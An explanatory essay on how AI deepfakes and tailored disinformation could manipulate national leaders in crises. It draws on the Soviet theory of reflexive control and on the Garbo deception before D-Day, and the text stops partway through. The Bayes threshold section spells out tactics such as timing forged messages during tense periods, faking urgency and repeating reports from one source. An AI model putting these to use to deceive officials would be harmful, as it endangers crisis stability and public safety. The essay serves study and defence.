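# AI-enabled manipulation of national leaders in crises

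## How leaders decide in a crisis and where manipulation enters

Manipulation means influencing a decision by deceiving the person who makes it or exploiting that person's weaknesses. The target of an open argument or threat, by contrast, knows who is asking and for what. In an international crisis, the targets of manipulation are presidents, prime ministers, defence ministers and their closest advisers. Governments tried to manipulate one another's leaders long before computers existed, and artificial intelligence (AI) now gives them and private groups new ways to do it.

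Leaders are vulnerable to manipulation in a crisis because a few of them decide quickly, on information they cannot check themselves. A president learns of a missile or a troop column from a summary, a map or a voice on the line rather than seeing it herself, and has to take most of what she is told on trust.

### From sensor to order

The decision chain carries information from sensors and reports through analysts and staff to the leader, and orders from the leader to the forces. The American chain for nuclear weapons is an extreme case, since one person holds the authority and can have only minutes to decide, but the public record on it is unusually good. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study done for the Pentagon at Congress's request, divides the process into assessing the situation, working out courses of action,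 and directing the forces. Advisers move back and forth between the first two while time allows, and the process can end without an order to fire.

A leader's decision starts with raw evidence, which for a missile attack comes from radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain and from satellites that watch for launches. False data has entered the warning system without any enemy's involvement. In 1979 human error put a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the live system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made it display an attack that was not happening. Chambers and colleagues add the newer risk that a third party might hack the system and inject false data. But the safeguards are strong. Analysts judge each warning against the international situation, two sensors that work on different physical principles must agree, and a conference then weighs independent sources. According to Chambers and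 colleagues, staff recognised every past false missile warning before it became a decision for the president.

Those checks cover missile warning. Much of what a leader sees and hears during a crisis, from news footage to a foreign minister's phone call, is checked much less strictly. In late 2025 the company Reality Defender supported a NATO experiment in which, according to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, experienced commanders ordered an attack on a fictional region after seeing a fake news report made with AI. The account comes from the company itself, which sells detection software, so it is weak evidence.

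The analyst also has to decide whether to warn the leader now or wait for another signal. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models that choice mathematically and applies the model to the days before Pearl Harbor. On 26 November 1941, US listening stations picked up the last radio traffic that they attributed to the Japanese carriers. After that there was silence, and analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines sent up reports such as "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters." The analysts may have meant only that they did not know where the fleet was, but a busy reader would have taken this as reassurance. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the silence was itself evidence, because a force bound for Hawaii was likely to stay off the air.

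A gatekeeper is the staff member who stands between the analysts and the leader and decides which calls, papers and people get through. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work of nuclear strategy first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) observed that a quick decision in a crisis may depend on who is present, whether a particular study is finished and how forceful one adviser is. Someone who fools the gatekeeper can therefore influence a decision by changing which people and papers reach the leader.

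Someone who contacts a leader on a private phone bypasses the gatekeeper. In May 2025 the FBI warned of text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior US officials. According to the summary of the notice in Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, the senders aimed to build rapport and then get into personal accounts. Deepfakes also threaten official lines, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* lists them among the threats to the hotlines between nuclear-armed states.

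Manipulation can also enter through the software that advisers use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries less about machines launching missiles than about AI in ordinary intelligence and planning systems, where its output can shape an assessment without anyone labelling it. The leader may not know that AI contributed. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, also points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects to be worst under stress and time pressure. On a Lawfare podcast, the journalist Joshua Keating asked what having a human in the loop means if all of that human's information comes from AI.

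The last place manipulation can enter is below the leader, in the orders sent to the forces. American nuclear launch orders are encrypted and authenticated, but an army's ordinary communications and a president's broadcasts to the troops are easier to imitate. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes the fake video of March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender. His office disowned it at once. The paper also describes the opposite danger, that soldiers whose commanders have taught them to expect fakes may ignore a genuine order.

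### Four kinds of manipulation

A defence that stops one kind of manipulation can be useless against another, so it helps to distinguish the kinds. The most familiar is false content, such as a forged document, a doctored recording or an invented order. In 2017 several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers, who did not need AI, spread fake quotations from its emir.

A false sender deceives the target about who is speaking, though the message may be ordinary. Before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, reports a recent fraud that used AI to impersonate the prime minister of Singapore. The fake prime minister joined a Zoom call, thanked the victim for his time and helped to take US$3.8 million from him. Checking the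 caller's identity would defeat this kind of impersonation, for instance by hanging up and ringing a number already known to be genuine (call-back verification).

Detecting forgeries would do nothing against true information selected to mislead. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the security scholar Herbert Lin lists both falsehoods and true but misleading material among the things that corrupt the information leaders depend on. Soviet theorists developed a doctrine, reflexive control, based on giving an opponent selected information so that he freely chooses what the sender wants.

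Sustained personal persuasion is slower. Over weeks or months, someone cultivates the leader or an adviser and exploits vanity, fear or an old grievance until the target leans the desired way. Each message may be honest, and the sender may be who he claims to be, but the target does not see his purpose. Real operations mix these methods. The Zelenskyy video combined false content with a false sender, and the impostors in the FBI's warning set out to win trust before they asked for anything.

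### Crisis stability and short decision times

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis sees an advantage in striking first or fears that it must. Hermann, writing on US–Soviet relations, emphasizes that each side must be confident that both still have strong reasons not to attack, even in a sudden and grave situation. A manipulator can damage that confidence without tampering with any weapons.

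Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational parties' fears of attack can feed on each other. He illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling found that the fears do not compound if both calculate coolly and each knows how likely the other is to attack unprovoked. Either that risk alone is large enough to make one of them strike, or neither does.

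The spiral of fear returns when leaders depend on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse, and adjusting it to make one error less likely makes the other more likely. A government that grows more afraid of surprise attack will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has reason to act on weaker evidence too. A manipulator can start this process by frightening only one government, and need not belong to either side. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns of the Australian National University with the point that a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others through an act whose source is unclear.

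Short decision times make all of this worse because they leave little time for checking. The Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates that a Russian missile would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and detection and assessment use up much of that time. The president then joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

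How typical that is remains disputed. Chambers and colleagues think a president would very rarely have reason to fire before the incoming missiles landed, and note that she can always decline to act. In the cases they consider more likely, such as a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon, the pressure would build over hours or days. They also stress that a leader can err by failing to act in time when action would have helped, so they advise keeping the ability to respond promptly. Even so, hours may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* describes a crisis workshop in which communications degraded as the scenario went on, and participants became less and less able to tell deliberate deception from technical failure.

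### The action threshold

A small piece of arithmetic shows where a false message does its work. Suppose a leader must either act as though an attack is coming or wait. Acting when no attack was coming costs C. Waiting when one was coming costs L. If the probability of attack is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C and the expected cost of waiting is p × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

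p > C / (C + L)

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability of an enemy attack above which the leader prefers acting to waiting. In his work on surprise attack, Schelling reached an equivalent rule, which compares the odds of attack with the ratio of the loss from wrongly attacking to the loss from wrongly holding back.

Take C = 30 and L = 70. The threshold is 30 / 100, or 30%. Before anything happens, the leader puts the probability of attack at 2%, far too low to act on. Then a threatening message arrives, of a kind that would turn up in 50% of real attacks and in 1% of other cases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

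(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.51

One message raises the probability from 2% to about 50%, well over the threshold, so the leader acts. If the message was forged, she has made a terrible mistake even though she followed the rule correctly.

The numbers are illustrative, and real leaders do not calculate this way. Nobody can put a number on how bad a war would be. Even Blum and Paté-Cornell, whose model is far richer, say it is meant to guide analysts rather than describe how people actually decide. The 1% in the example also cannot hold once fakes become common, a problem best discussed with escalation.

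The calculation still helps show what a manipulator can exploit. In a calm month, with a prior of 0.1%, the same message would raise the leader's estimate only to about 5%. In a bad week, with a prior of 10%, it would raise the estimate to about 85%, so a manipulator would do better to send it during a crisis. An adviser can also lower the threshold from 30% to 10%, without any false evidence, by persuading the leader that the harm from waiting wrongly would be 270 instead of 70. A manipulator can use the same factors in reverse to lull the leader, trying to keep the estimate below the threshold while a real attack is prepared.

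Repetition can also manipulate a leader. Suppose a more cautious leader has a threshold of 80%. The first message leaves her estimate at about 50%, so she waits. A second report of equal strength raises it to 98% if she takes it as independent confirmation. If one forger produced both, the second report should not have changed her estimate at all. Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on one another as a single source, and revise their trust in a source's earlier reports whenever it sends a new one. This is sound practice, but it is hard to keep up in the middle of the night.

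The formula also leaves out the sensible option of checking first. A leader with a day to decide can ask for another photograph or call the other government, but one with eight minutes may have just the formula's two choices. A manipulator therefore gains a lot by making a matter look urgent, whether or not it is.

### What AI could change

A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that imitates a real person or event. Byman and colleagues described a method in 2023 in which one neural network produces fakes, a second tries to distinguish them from genuine material, and the first learns from the fakes that the second catches. Forgers can replace the second network with a new detection program and train against it, so detectors tend to become less effective over time.

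A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that is trained on text and can write, converse and analyse documents. It can draft a diplomatic cable in the right style, keep up a correspondence for months, or summarise a thousand pages in one for a minister. The ability to summarise makes it useful to the victim of manipulation as well as to the attacker.

The clearest change is that manipulation takes less money and expertise. Byman and colleagues estimated that someone with a reasonable background in machine learning could produce many deepfake videos on hardware costing no more than $10,000, and that almost any country's intelligence service could do so easily. Lin similarly argues that language models produce text in enormous volume and require far less expertise, which increases the number of possible senders. The volume itself can also do harm, and the Bulletin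 of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes a warning that AI may raise the risk of nuclear escalation partly by overloading analysts and leaving less time for decisions.

Deepfakes have also become more realistic. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, and *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) says the fakes were fairly easy to spot then. By 2025, *Pyrite or Panic?* (Wilde, 2025) described them as both easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings. The hard evidence that they work comes from fraud. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a scheme that used faked voices and video of executives and lawyers. Sums that large show that the imitations can fool people with every reason to be careful about money. But a head of government has a staff, secure lines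 and an intelligence service to ask, so success against companies is limited evidence that deepfakes could sway a president's decision.

Tailoring a message to what is known about one person may matter most for leaders, because there are few of them and much about them is public. Shanahan expects adversaries to aim tailored disinformation at the judgment of senior political and military figures. NTI (2025) lists attacks that use AI and big data to target the people responsible for nuclear security among the new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces. These are forecasts by people who know the system well, but there is much less evidence for them than for claims about cost or realism.

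## Reflexive control: the Soviet and Russian theory

Soviet officials at first dismissed cybernetics, the study of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience. By 1956 they had accepted it because they wanted better technology and fewer costly mistakes, according to *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (Chotikul, 1986), a study written for the US military. Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician, developed the theory of reflexive control in the early 1960s while working on military computers. His group at the defence ministry's First Computer Centre wrote algorithms to help commanders make decisions.

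Lefebvre's colleagues relied on game theory and on the cautious rule of picking the plan with the best guaranteed result, whatever the enemy did. In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a system in which one part simulated his own side's decisions, a second simulated the adversary's, and a third made the choice. Critics objected that a sound decision could not depend on what the enemy might decide. Lefebvre replied that his side could influence the enemy's decisions by changing the information the enemy received.

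In 1967 he defined reflexive control as the process by which one party transfers to another the grounds for making a decision (quoted in Klarić and Mandić, 2024, *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*). The grounds can be a fact, a goal or a rule of thumb. The opponent himself reasons from them to the conclusion the sender wanted. Later military writers made the hostile purpose explicit. Colonel S. Leonenko wrote in 1995 that the goal was to prompt the enemy to make a decision unfavourable to himself (Thomas, 2004, *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*). The idea is still in use. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) cites a 2018 Russian glossary that describes "persuading" an enemy, in inverted commas, to make a decision that the controlling side has already chosen.

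How much the Soviet state valued the theory is less certain. Chotikul reports that a KGB officer wrote a classified report on Lefebvre's work in the late 1960s, and that the subject then became secret. The claim about secrecy came from Lefebvre, who had moved to the United States and was eager for Americans to take reflexive control seriously. A 1976 book by Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the General Staff and D. S. Kontorov is firmer evidence, and it discusses the theory openly. Yet Major General M. D. Ionov, who began writing about the theory in the 1970s, had to call it "control of the enemy" because no Soviet military encyclopaedia listed the term "reflexive control".

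### The filter and its weak link

A filter is the set of concepts, habits and sources a decision-maker uses to separate true and useful information from the rest. According to Leonenko, it develops from intelligence reports, knowledge and experience, and the main task of reflexive control is to find its weak link.

A hypothetical defence minister distrusts foreign diplomats but trusts intercepted radio traffic, because an intercept once saved her troops. An opponent who has studied her career knows this and wants her to move her reserves north, so he lets her overhear officers discussing an attack there. She orders the move without any suggestion from him and defends it to sceptical colleagues as her own judgment. The deception works because she assumes that people tell the truth on a channel they believe to be private.

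Lefebvre expressed such moves in algebra. In a simplified version of his notation, S(y) is the picture of the situation in Y's mind, and S(yx) is that picture as X imagines it. The basic move is

S(yx) → S(y)

X chooses the picture he wants Y to hold and then plants it in Y's mind. X can also transfer a goal, a decision, or a doctrine (a way of solving problems). Longer chains represent what Y thinks X believes. The notation tracks who holds which picture, but it doesn't show X how to make Y believe anything.

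In 1987 the American analyst Clifford Reid, using only Soviet sources, sorted reflexive control moves into ten types. They include giving the opponent a false picture of the situation, posing a threat he must rationally respond to, misleading him about one's own doctrine, working through a third party, and turning reflexive control against an opponent who is himself practising it. Thomas remarks in his 2004 article that the first seven types are essentially the principles of deception.

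Lefebvre also distinguished constructive reflexive control, which leads the enemy to a particular decision, from destructive control, which paralyses the enemy's decision-making. Destructive control requires much less of the sender, who needs to know only what will confuse the target. Chotikul adds that Soviet experiments showed control could work without feedback on how the target is responding. Operating without feedback takes fewer resources, but it leaves the sender unable to tell whether his message or something else produced the decision, a problem historians share.

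### Degrees of reflexion

Leonenko ranked the sides in a conflict by how far each takes the other's thinking into account. A side that acts regardless of its opponent has degree 0. A side with degree 1 models its opponent but assumes the opponent is not modelling it. A side with degree 2 realises that its opponent has degree 1 and takes this into account.

Suppose an attacker can reach a town in four hours by a northern road or six by a southern road, and the defender can block only one. An attacker with degree 0 takes the northern road because it is quicker. A defender with degree 1 expects this and blocks it. An attacker with degree 2 expects the block and goes south. So far he has only predicted what the defender will do. Reflexive control begins when he also sends a few noisy lorries up the northern road to give the defender more reason to block it.

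The attacker needs to be exactly one step ahead of the defender, so he must know how this particular defender thinks. If the defender guards the southern road only because his barracks are there, without thinking about the attacker, an attacker who expects more elaborate reasoning drives straight into him. Thomas's summary of the theory, in which the side with the highest degree has the best chance of winning, is therefore not quite right. Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole had a rank of zero and Soviet society a rank of one, though it is hard to see how anyone could have measured this.

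In 1999, the Russian naval captain F. Chausov measured a plan's risk by comparing the effectiveness it guarantees against any enemy action with the effectiveness the commander projects. If the southern route succeeds 90% of the time when the defender goes north but only 20% of the time when he does not, an attacker who wrongly expects him to go north overestimates the chance of success by 70 percentage points. Lefebvre's critics had already raised the danger of misjudging the enemy in 1963.

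Mathematicians have since studied this kind of reasoning. Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, define a reflexive game as one whose players base their decisions on a hierarchy of beliefs, including beliefs about one another's beliefs. They relate such games to the "level-k" models of Western economists. In these models, a level-0 player usually acts at random, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player to level-1 players.

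In a well-known experiment, each participant names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A level-1 player expects the others to choose at random, averaging 50, and so names 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to name 33 and so names 22. Experimenters observe 33 and 22 most often, as Novikov (2026) notes in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, and people rarely reason more than two levels deep. A planner would therefore gain little from Lefebvre's longer chains of reasoning.

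Novikov also notes that reflexive control assumes the target will accept a message without considering why it was sent. In standard models of cheap talk, where a speaker can send any message without penalty, the listener does consider the speaker's motives. If the target doesn't, a false belief can last until the target observes something that contradicts it. This is a demanding assumption for presidents, who have staff whose job is to be suspicious, but it is less demanding in the middle of the night, when fewer of those staff are available.

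### Ionov's methods and Komov's list

In 1995 Ionov grouped the methods of reflexive control into four categories, which Thomas describes in detail. The first is pressure, which includes issuing ultimatums, threatening sanctions, raising alert levels and giving powers to an irresponsible person so that the enemy fears what he might do. Many of these are open threats, so Ionov's subject is wider than manipulation. Another category is false information, which includes building mock installations, bluffing about new weapons and deliberately losing important documents.

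His third heading is influence on the enemy's decision algorithm, the routine by which the enemy turns information into orders. A government might publish a distorted version of its doctrine, or keep holding routine-looking exercises until the enemy stops paying attention to them. The last heading is the time the enemy has to decide. An attacker can start fighting unexpectedly, or supply information about a similar past conflict so that the enemy jumps to a conclusion.

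Pressure, false information and haste directly affect a leader's calculation of when to act. Changing the leader's decision algorithm takes longer, because the sender has to teach the leader's staff to misread a signal well before sending it.

Colonel S. A. Komov, writing in 1997, renamed reflexive control the "intellectual" methods of information warfare and listed about a dozen. Some, such as tiring out enemy troops with useless operations, concern the battlefield. Four bear more directly on leaders:

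- Overload means sending the enemy a very large number of messages, or a large amount of conflicting information.
- Paralysis means making him perceive a specific threat to a vital interest or a weak spot.
- Division means convincing him that he must act against the interests of his own coalition.
- Provocation means pushing him into an action that benefits the other side.

Overload affects analysts and gatekeepers first, and the leader may notice only that her briefing is late and vague. Provocation is the greatest danger to crisis stability because the target may respond by attacking. Against an alliance, though, division could be the better choice, because one frightened member can delay a joint decision without any use of force.

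### The leader as a target, and the computer

Russian writers wanted information about individuals as well as armies. Druzhinin and Kontorov called for knowledge of the enemy leadership's personal qualities, relationships and emotional state. Leonenko's later article treats commanders' biographies, habits and psychological weaknesses as material for deception. A 2014 Russian military article, quoted by Klarić and Mandić, names presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers among the people who merit individual attention. It discusses both distorting facts and imposing emotional impressions on the person targeted.

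In 2015 two other officers, V. G. Kazakov and A. N. Kiriushin, proposed a dedicated force to study opponents and advise commanders on how to influence them. Specialists need a long time for such studies, which is one reason to take AI-built profiles of officials seriously. All of this is evidence of what officers recommended, not that anyone compiled such files on particular leaders or that the files helped.

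Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control either harder or easier. A computer that processes data quickly and accurately may expose a deception, but it lacks human intuition, so in other cases it could be easier to fool than an officer who senses that something is off. He wanted Russian forces to deceive reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people. Thomas gives the example of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo, who fooled NATO's sensors and drew its fire onto fake targets.

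Leonenko wrote about the computers of 1995, but his argument also applies to language models, which can pick out the one report that does not fit or repeat a planted report in a fluent summary.

### Three standard examples

Writers on reflexive control often illustrate it with three cases, none of which involved AI. In one, according to Thomas, the Soviet authorities paraded fake intercontinental missiles with enormous warheads. They knew that foreign attachés attended parades, which were among the few places to gather military information legally, and would report everything in detail. Western intelligence services that looked further would find more planted evidence. The ultimate aim was to make foreign scientists waste time and money copying technology that did not exist.

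The story fits the theory very well, with the attachés' habits as the weak link. But Thomas's only source is a May 1999 article in the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets*, and he doesn't name any Western project that the fakes misdirected.

One case dates from October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin were occupying the Russian parliament building. According to Thomas, the police let demonstrators overrun one of their communications posts. Then, on an unused radio frequency, two officers staged a conversation about storming the building. One said repeatedly that they must get "the Chechen", meaning the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and kill him if necessary. Within minutes Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi came out onto the balcony and told the crowd to capture the Ostankino television station. This gave Yeltsin grounds to move against them.

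Thomas heard this from one interior ministry lieutenant in Moscow in 1994. He introduces the story with "reputedly" but concludes that the operation worked. Even if the lieutenant was right about the radio trick, its effect is a guess, because people trying to take over a country would want its television station anyway. To show that the broadcast influenced Khasbulatov and Rutskoi, one would need evidence that they heard it, believed it and changed their plans.

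Some Russians regard the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, as a classic American use of reflexive control. In their view, the United States exaggerated the programme's progress and drew the Soviet Union into a ruinous effort to keep up. Major General N. I. Turko, who taught at the General Staff Academy, believed that American information weapons had done more than any other weapons to bring down the Soviet Union.

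That reading assumes the overspending was planned. Reagan may simply have wanted the defences, and a government can overspend in response to a rival even if the rival didn't intend it. People who suspect reflexive control can see it almost anywhere. Thomas reports that some Russians went on to ask whether information warfare was itself an American idea meant to lure them into overspending.

### How it compares with other ideas

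The closest American concept is perception management. Thomas distinguishes the two by noting that Russian theorists hope to control a subject, while Americans hope to manage one. A planner using perception management may be satisfied if a foreign government sees his country more favourably. Reflexive control aims for a particular decision chosen in advance, which makes it more ambitious and easier to get wrong. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, describes the method as changing how the other side perceives its "utility sets", roughly what it believes it stands to gain or lose. An operation can change that perception without making any false statements.

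The Institute for the Study of War's *A Primer on Russian Cognitive Warfare* calls Russia a model for China, Iran and North Korea, and traces the Russian practice of influencing an opponent's reasoning and decisions back to Lefebvre. This is an American judgment about Chinese behaviour, and it does not establish that Chinese strategists borrowed from Lefebvre. China also has its own long tradition of writing about stratagems to draw on.

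### The dispute over whether it works

The most serious objection to the theory is that nothing could prove it wrong. Lefebvre counted all provocation, lying and deception as reflexive control, so every successful trick confirms the theory. The lack of any visible trick can confirm it too. Chotikul warned in 1986 that appearing unthreatening was probably the main element of reflexive control, and that friendlier Soviet behaviour was therefore no reason to relax. By that reasoning, a friendly Soviet Union was possibly even more dangerous than a hostile one.

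Klarić and Mandić, who tried to observe reflexive control in Serbia, compare it to the Yeti because it is often discussed but hard to observe. They cite a survey in which 69% of people in Serbia agreed that the West was working to destroy their identity, values and way of life. The figure does not show that Moscow steered any decision by Serbia's president, though a public with these views is certainly useful to Moscow. *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* describes many claims about Russian interference as informed speculation because there is no framework to validate them. It then offers reflexive control as a candidate, but the concept is so elastic that it is poorly suited to validating such claims.

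A related complaint is that Western analysts have made too much of the theory. Klarić and Mandić observe that the phrase now appears far more often in Western writing on Russian information warfare than in Russian sources. Thomas's 2019 paper partly answers this by citing Russian military articles on the subject from every few years since the mid-1990s. But Thomas also stretches the term to cover an email that tricked supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny into infecting their own computers, and even the publication of Russia's military doctrine. *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad* aims to separate the concept from loose talk of "hybrid war" and a "Gerasimov doctrine" and return it to its own scientific tradition.

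The practice is older than the theory, which drew on cybernetics. OTH Journal (2017) finds the essence of reflexive control in the campaigns of the American generals Nathanael Greene and Ulysses Grant, who forced their opponents into bad decisions.

Chotikul expected sceptics to say that nobody can reduce human thought to exact quantities, and conceded that they might be right. She weakened her case by then describing Soviet research into psychic influence as a refinement of reflexive control. It is fair to accuse anyone who promises a science of controlling presidents of pseudoscience, but much less fair to dismiss reflexive games that way, since experimenters can test with volunteers how deeply people reason about one another.

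Chotikul's better argument was that the theory is useful even if it never becomes exact, because it makes planners study how an enemy thinks and work through moves and countermoves. Russian military writing strongly supports the theory as a description of what some officers try to do, but their results are less certain. The Institute for the Study of War, which regards this kind of warfare as central to Russian strategy, says that Russian information operations regularly succeed only in part, fail or backfire. Mitrakiev and Dimitrov (2024), in *The Need for Emotional Cues Analysis in OSINT in Countering Reflexive Control*, judge the effectiveness of reflexive control in the conflict with Ukraine to be "varying but notable".

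Showing that reflexive control worked in a particular case would require records of what decision the planners wanted beforehand and of why the target made it. The planners' papers are unavailable for recent Russian operations, such as the "dirty bomb" calls to Western defence ministers in October 2022. Historians do have both sides' papers for the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. No Soviet theorist was involved in that operation, but Novikov describes a game-theoretic study of that kind of deception as almost exactly Lefebvre's subject.

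## Misleading Hitler about the Normandy landings, 1944

By early 1944 the Germans knew that the Allies would soon invade western Europe, and no deception could have hidden it. The British and Americans could still mislead Hitler and his generals about where the main attack would come, and Operation Fortitude South was their plan to do so. AI had no part in it. *What's the context?* (2014), by British government historians, quotes the aim of the wider deception effort: to persuade the enemy to put his forces where they would least interfere with the invasion, and to deceive him about its strength, timing and objectives.

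Until the landings, the Allies pretended that they would invade at the Pas-de-Calais, the part of France nearest England. Once troops were ashore in Normandy, the Allies pretended that the landing there was a feint to draw off German reserves before the main attack at Calais. Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, a study of surprise in war, describes the plan as one deception inside another, designed so that the second could still work if the first failed.

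According to an official British despatch in The Gazette, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt commanded German forces in the west, and Field Marshal Erwin Rommel led the larger of his two army groups. Rommel's Seventh Army held Normandy and Brittany, and his Fifteenth Army held the Pas-de-Calais and Flanders. The deceivers wanted the Fifteenth Army to stay where it was.

### An invented army and its spies

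To make the threat of a second landing believable, the Allies assigned 11 nonexistent divisions to the First US Army Group, which had begun as a real planning headquarters. According to *Agent GARBO*, MI5's account of its most famous double agent, the Allies pretended that this force had 150,000 men in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. Fake radio traffic and physical decoys supported the story.

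The Germans also heard the false story from people they believed were their own spies. The Abwehr, the German intelligence service, had sent 21 agents into England before Germany's planned invasion. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, a US Air Force staff college paper, reports that 20 surrendered or were captured by the British and the other killed himself. The Abwehr had told each new agent to contact one already in place, but those earlier agents worked for MI5.

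Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, was unusual because he began deceiving the Germans on his own. He persuaded the Abwehr to send him to London, went to Lisbon instead, and made up his reports from a guidebook and library magazines. The British brought him to London in April 1942, called him Garbo and paired him with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. Together they invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories and wrote 315 letters averaging 2,000 words.

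MI5 earned the Germans' trust partly by sending them true information too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive when the news was useless. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that the last reports were "magnificent".

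Another double agent, Brutus, also reported from an imaginary network. He was Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer whom the Abwehr had recruited and sent to England, where he offered his services to MI5. Garbo's and Brutus's reports agreed with the fake radio traffic, but British planners controlled all three sources.

### How the British knew what Berlin believed

Tavares calls Fortitude a "closed loop". The Twenty Committee, which coordinated the double agents, approved a false report, and an agent sent it to his German controller. The controller passed it to Berlin in the Enigma cipher. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read these messages, which showed the planners how far the Germans believed the story. The planners then changed the parts that Berlin doubted.

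This feedback was fast. On 6 June 1944, decrypted German naval signals reached the Admiralty roughly two and a half to three and a half hours after interception, according to records published by Bletchley Park. Those signals came from ships and naval bases rather than from spies' controllers, but they show how quickly the system could work.

Feedback had helped the British find Pujol. While he was still inventing reports in Lisbon, decrypts showed German submarines preparing to attack a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta. Pujol had made the convoy up, and when he showed an MI6 officer the message he had sent, the British realised who had misled the submarines and how much the Germans trusted him. The Abwehr also sent its agents questionnaires, from which the British could work out what it already knew and what it was planning.

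Soviet writers on reflexive control thought an operation could work without feedback, but without it the British planners would have had to guess whether the Germans believed them. If Berlin had stopped believing in Patton's army, the planners could have kept sending reports about it for months, and each report would have given German analysts another chance to discover the deception.

Codebreakers could learn from an intercepted order what Hitler or a general had decided, but seldom why. This matters when judging the effect of Garbo's most famous message.

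### The message of 9 June

To protect his reputation, Garbo was to warn the Germans of the invasion too late for them to use the warning. He told them to listen at 3 a.m. on 6 June, but their radio operator did not answer. Garbo complained that he could not accept such negligence, and MI5 says the missed warning made the Germans consider him even more reliable.

The Allies' position ashore was still weak. On 8 June, according to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO*, the German high command authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and forces of the Fifteenth Army to move to Normandy. Fortitude was supposed to keep these reinforcements away.

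The next day, Garbo reported to Madrid that he had consulted his agents in London and that strong forces in south-east and eastern England had taken no part in the fighting. He concluded that Normandy was a diversion and that the decisive attack would come elsewhere, probably at the Pas-de-Calais, which the Allies had been bombing and could easily reach from their airbases. He added that there had been 75 divisions in England before the landings, a figure he attributed to another of his invented sources.

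BBC News' *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reproduces the version of the message that Madrid forwarded to Berlin by Enigma on the morning of 9 June. It was addressed to "Herold", probably General Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations. An intelligence officer at headquarters noted on the message that it confirmed the view already held there, and it was then passed to Jodl and Hitler. On 10 June the Germans halted the 1st SS Panzer Division.

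MI5 says the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas-de-Calais through July and August. For comparison, Whaley counts 59 German divisions on the whole western front on the day of the landings. Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move divisions from the Pas-de-Calais to Normandy. At the end of July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

### How much the message caused

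MI5 gives Garbo's message most of the credit for the change in German plans. The order of events supports this, since the Germans ordered reinforcements on 8 June, received the message on 9 June and stopped the armoured division on 10 June. Four weeks after the landings, MI5 told Churchill it was "known for a fact" that the Germans had at one time intended to move divisions from the Pas-de-Calais to Normandy. This is good evidence that the Germans changed their plan, but it doesn't establish why, and MI5 was reporting on its own agent.

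There is also good evidence that the Germans expected an attack at Calais before they heard from Garbo. *Nazis thought D-Day landings were a feint* (Ward) describes intercepted signals from early on 6 June that ordered commandants in the Pas-de-Calais to rearward positions because an invasion seemed likely there. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *D-Day June 6, 1944*, Hitler had insisted beforehand that any first attack would be a decoy. The Allies clearly still had unused divisions in Britain, and Calais was still the shortest crossing, so a cautious general could have kept troops there without any spy's help.

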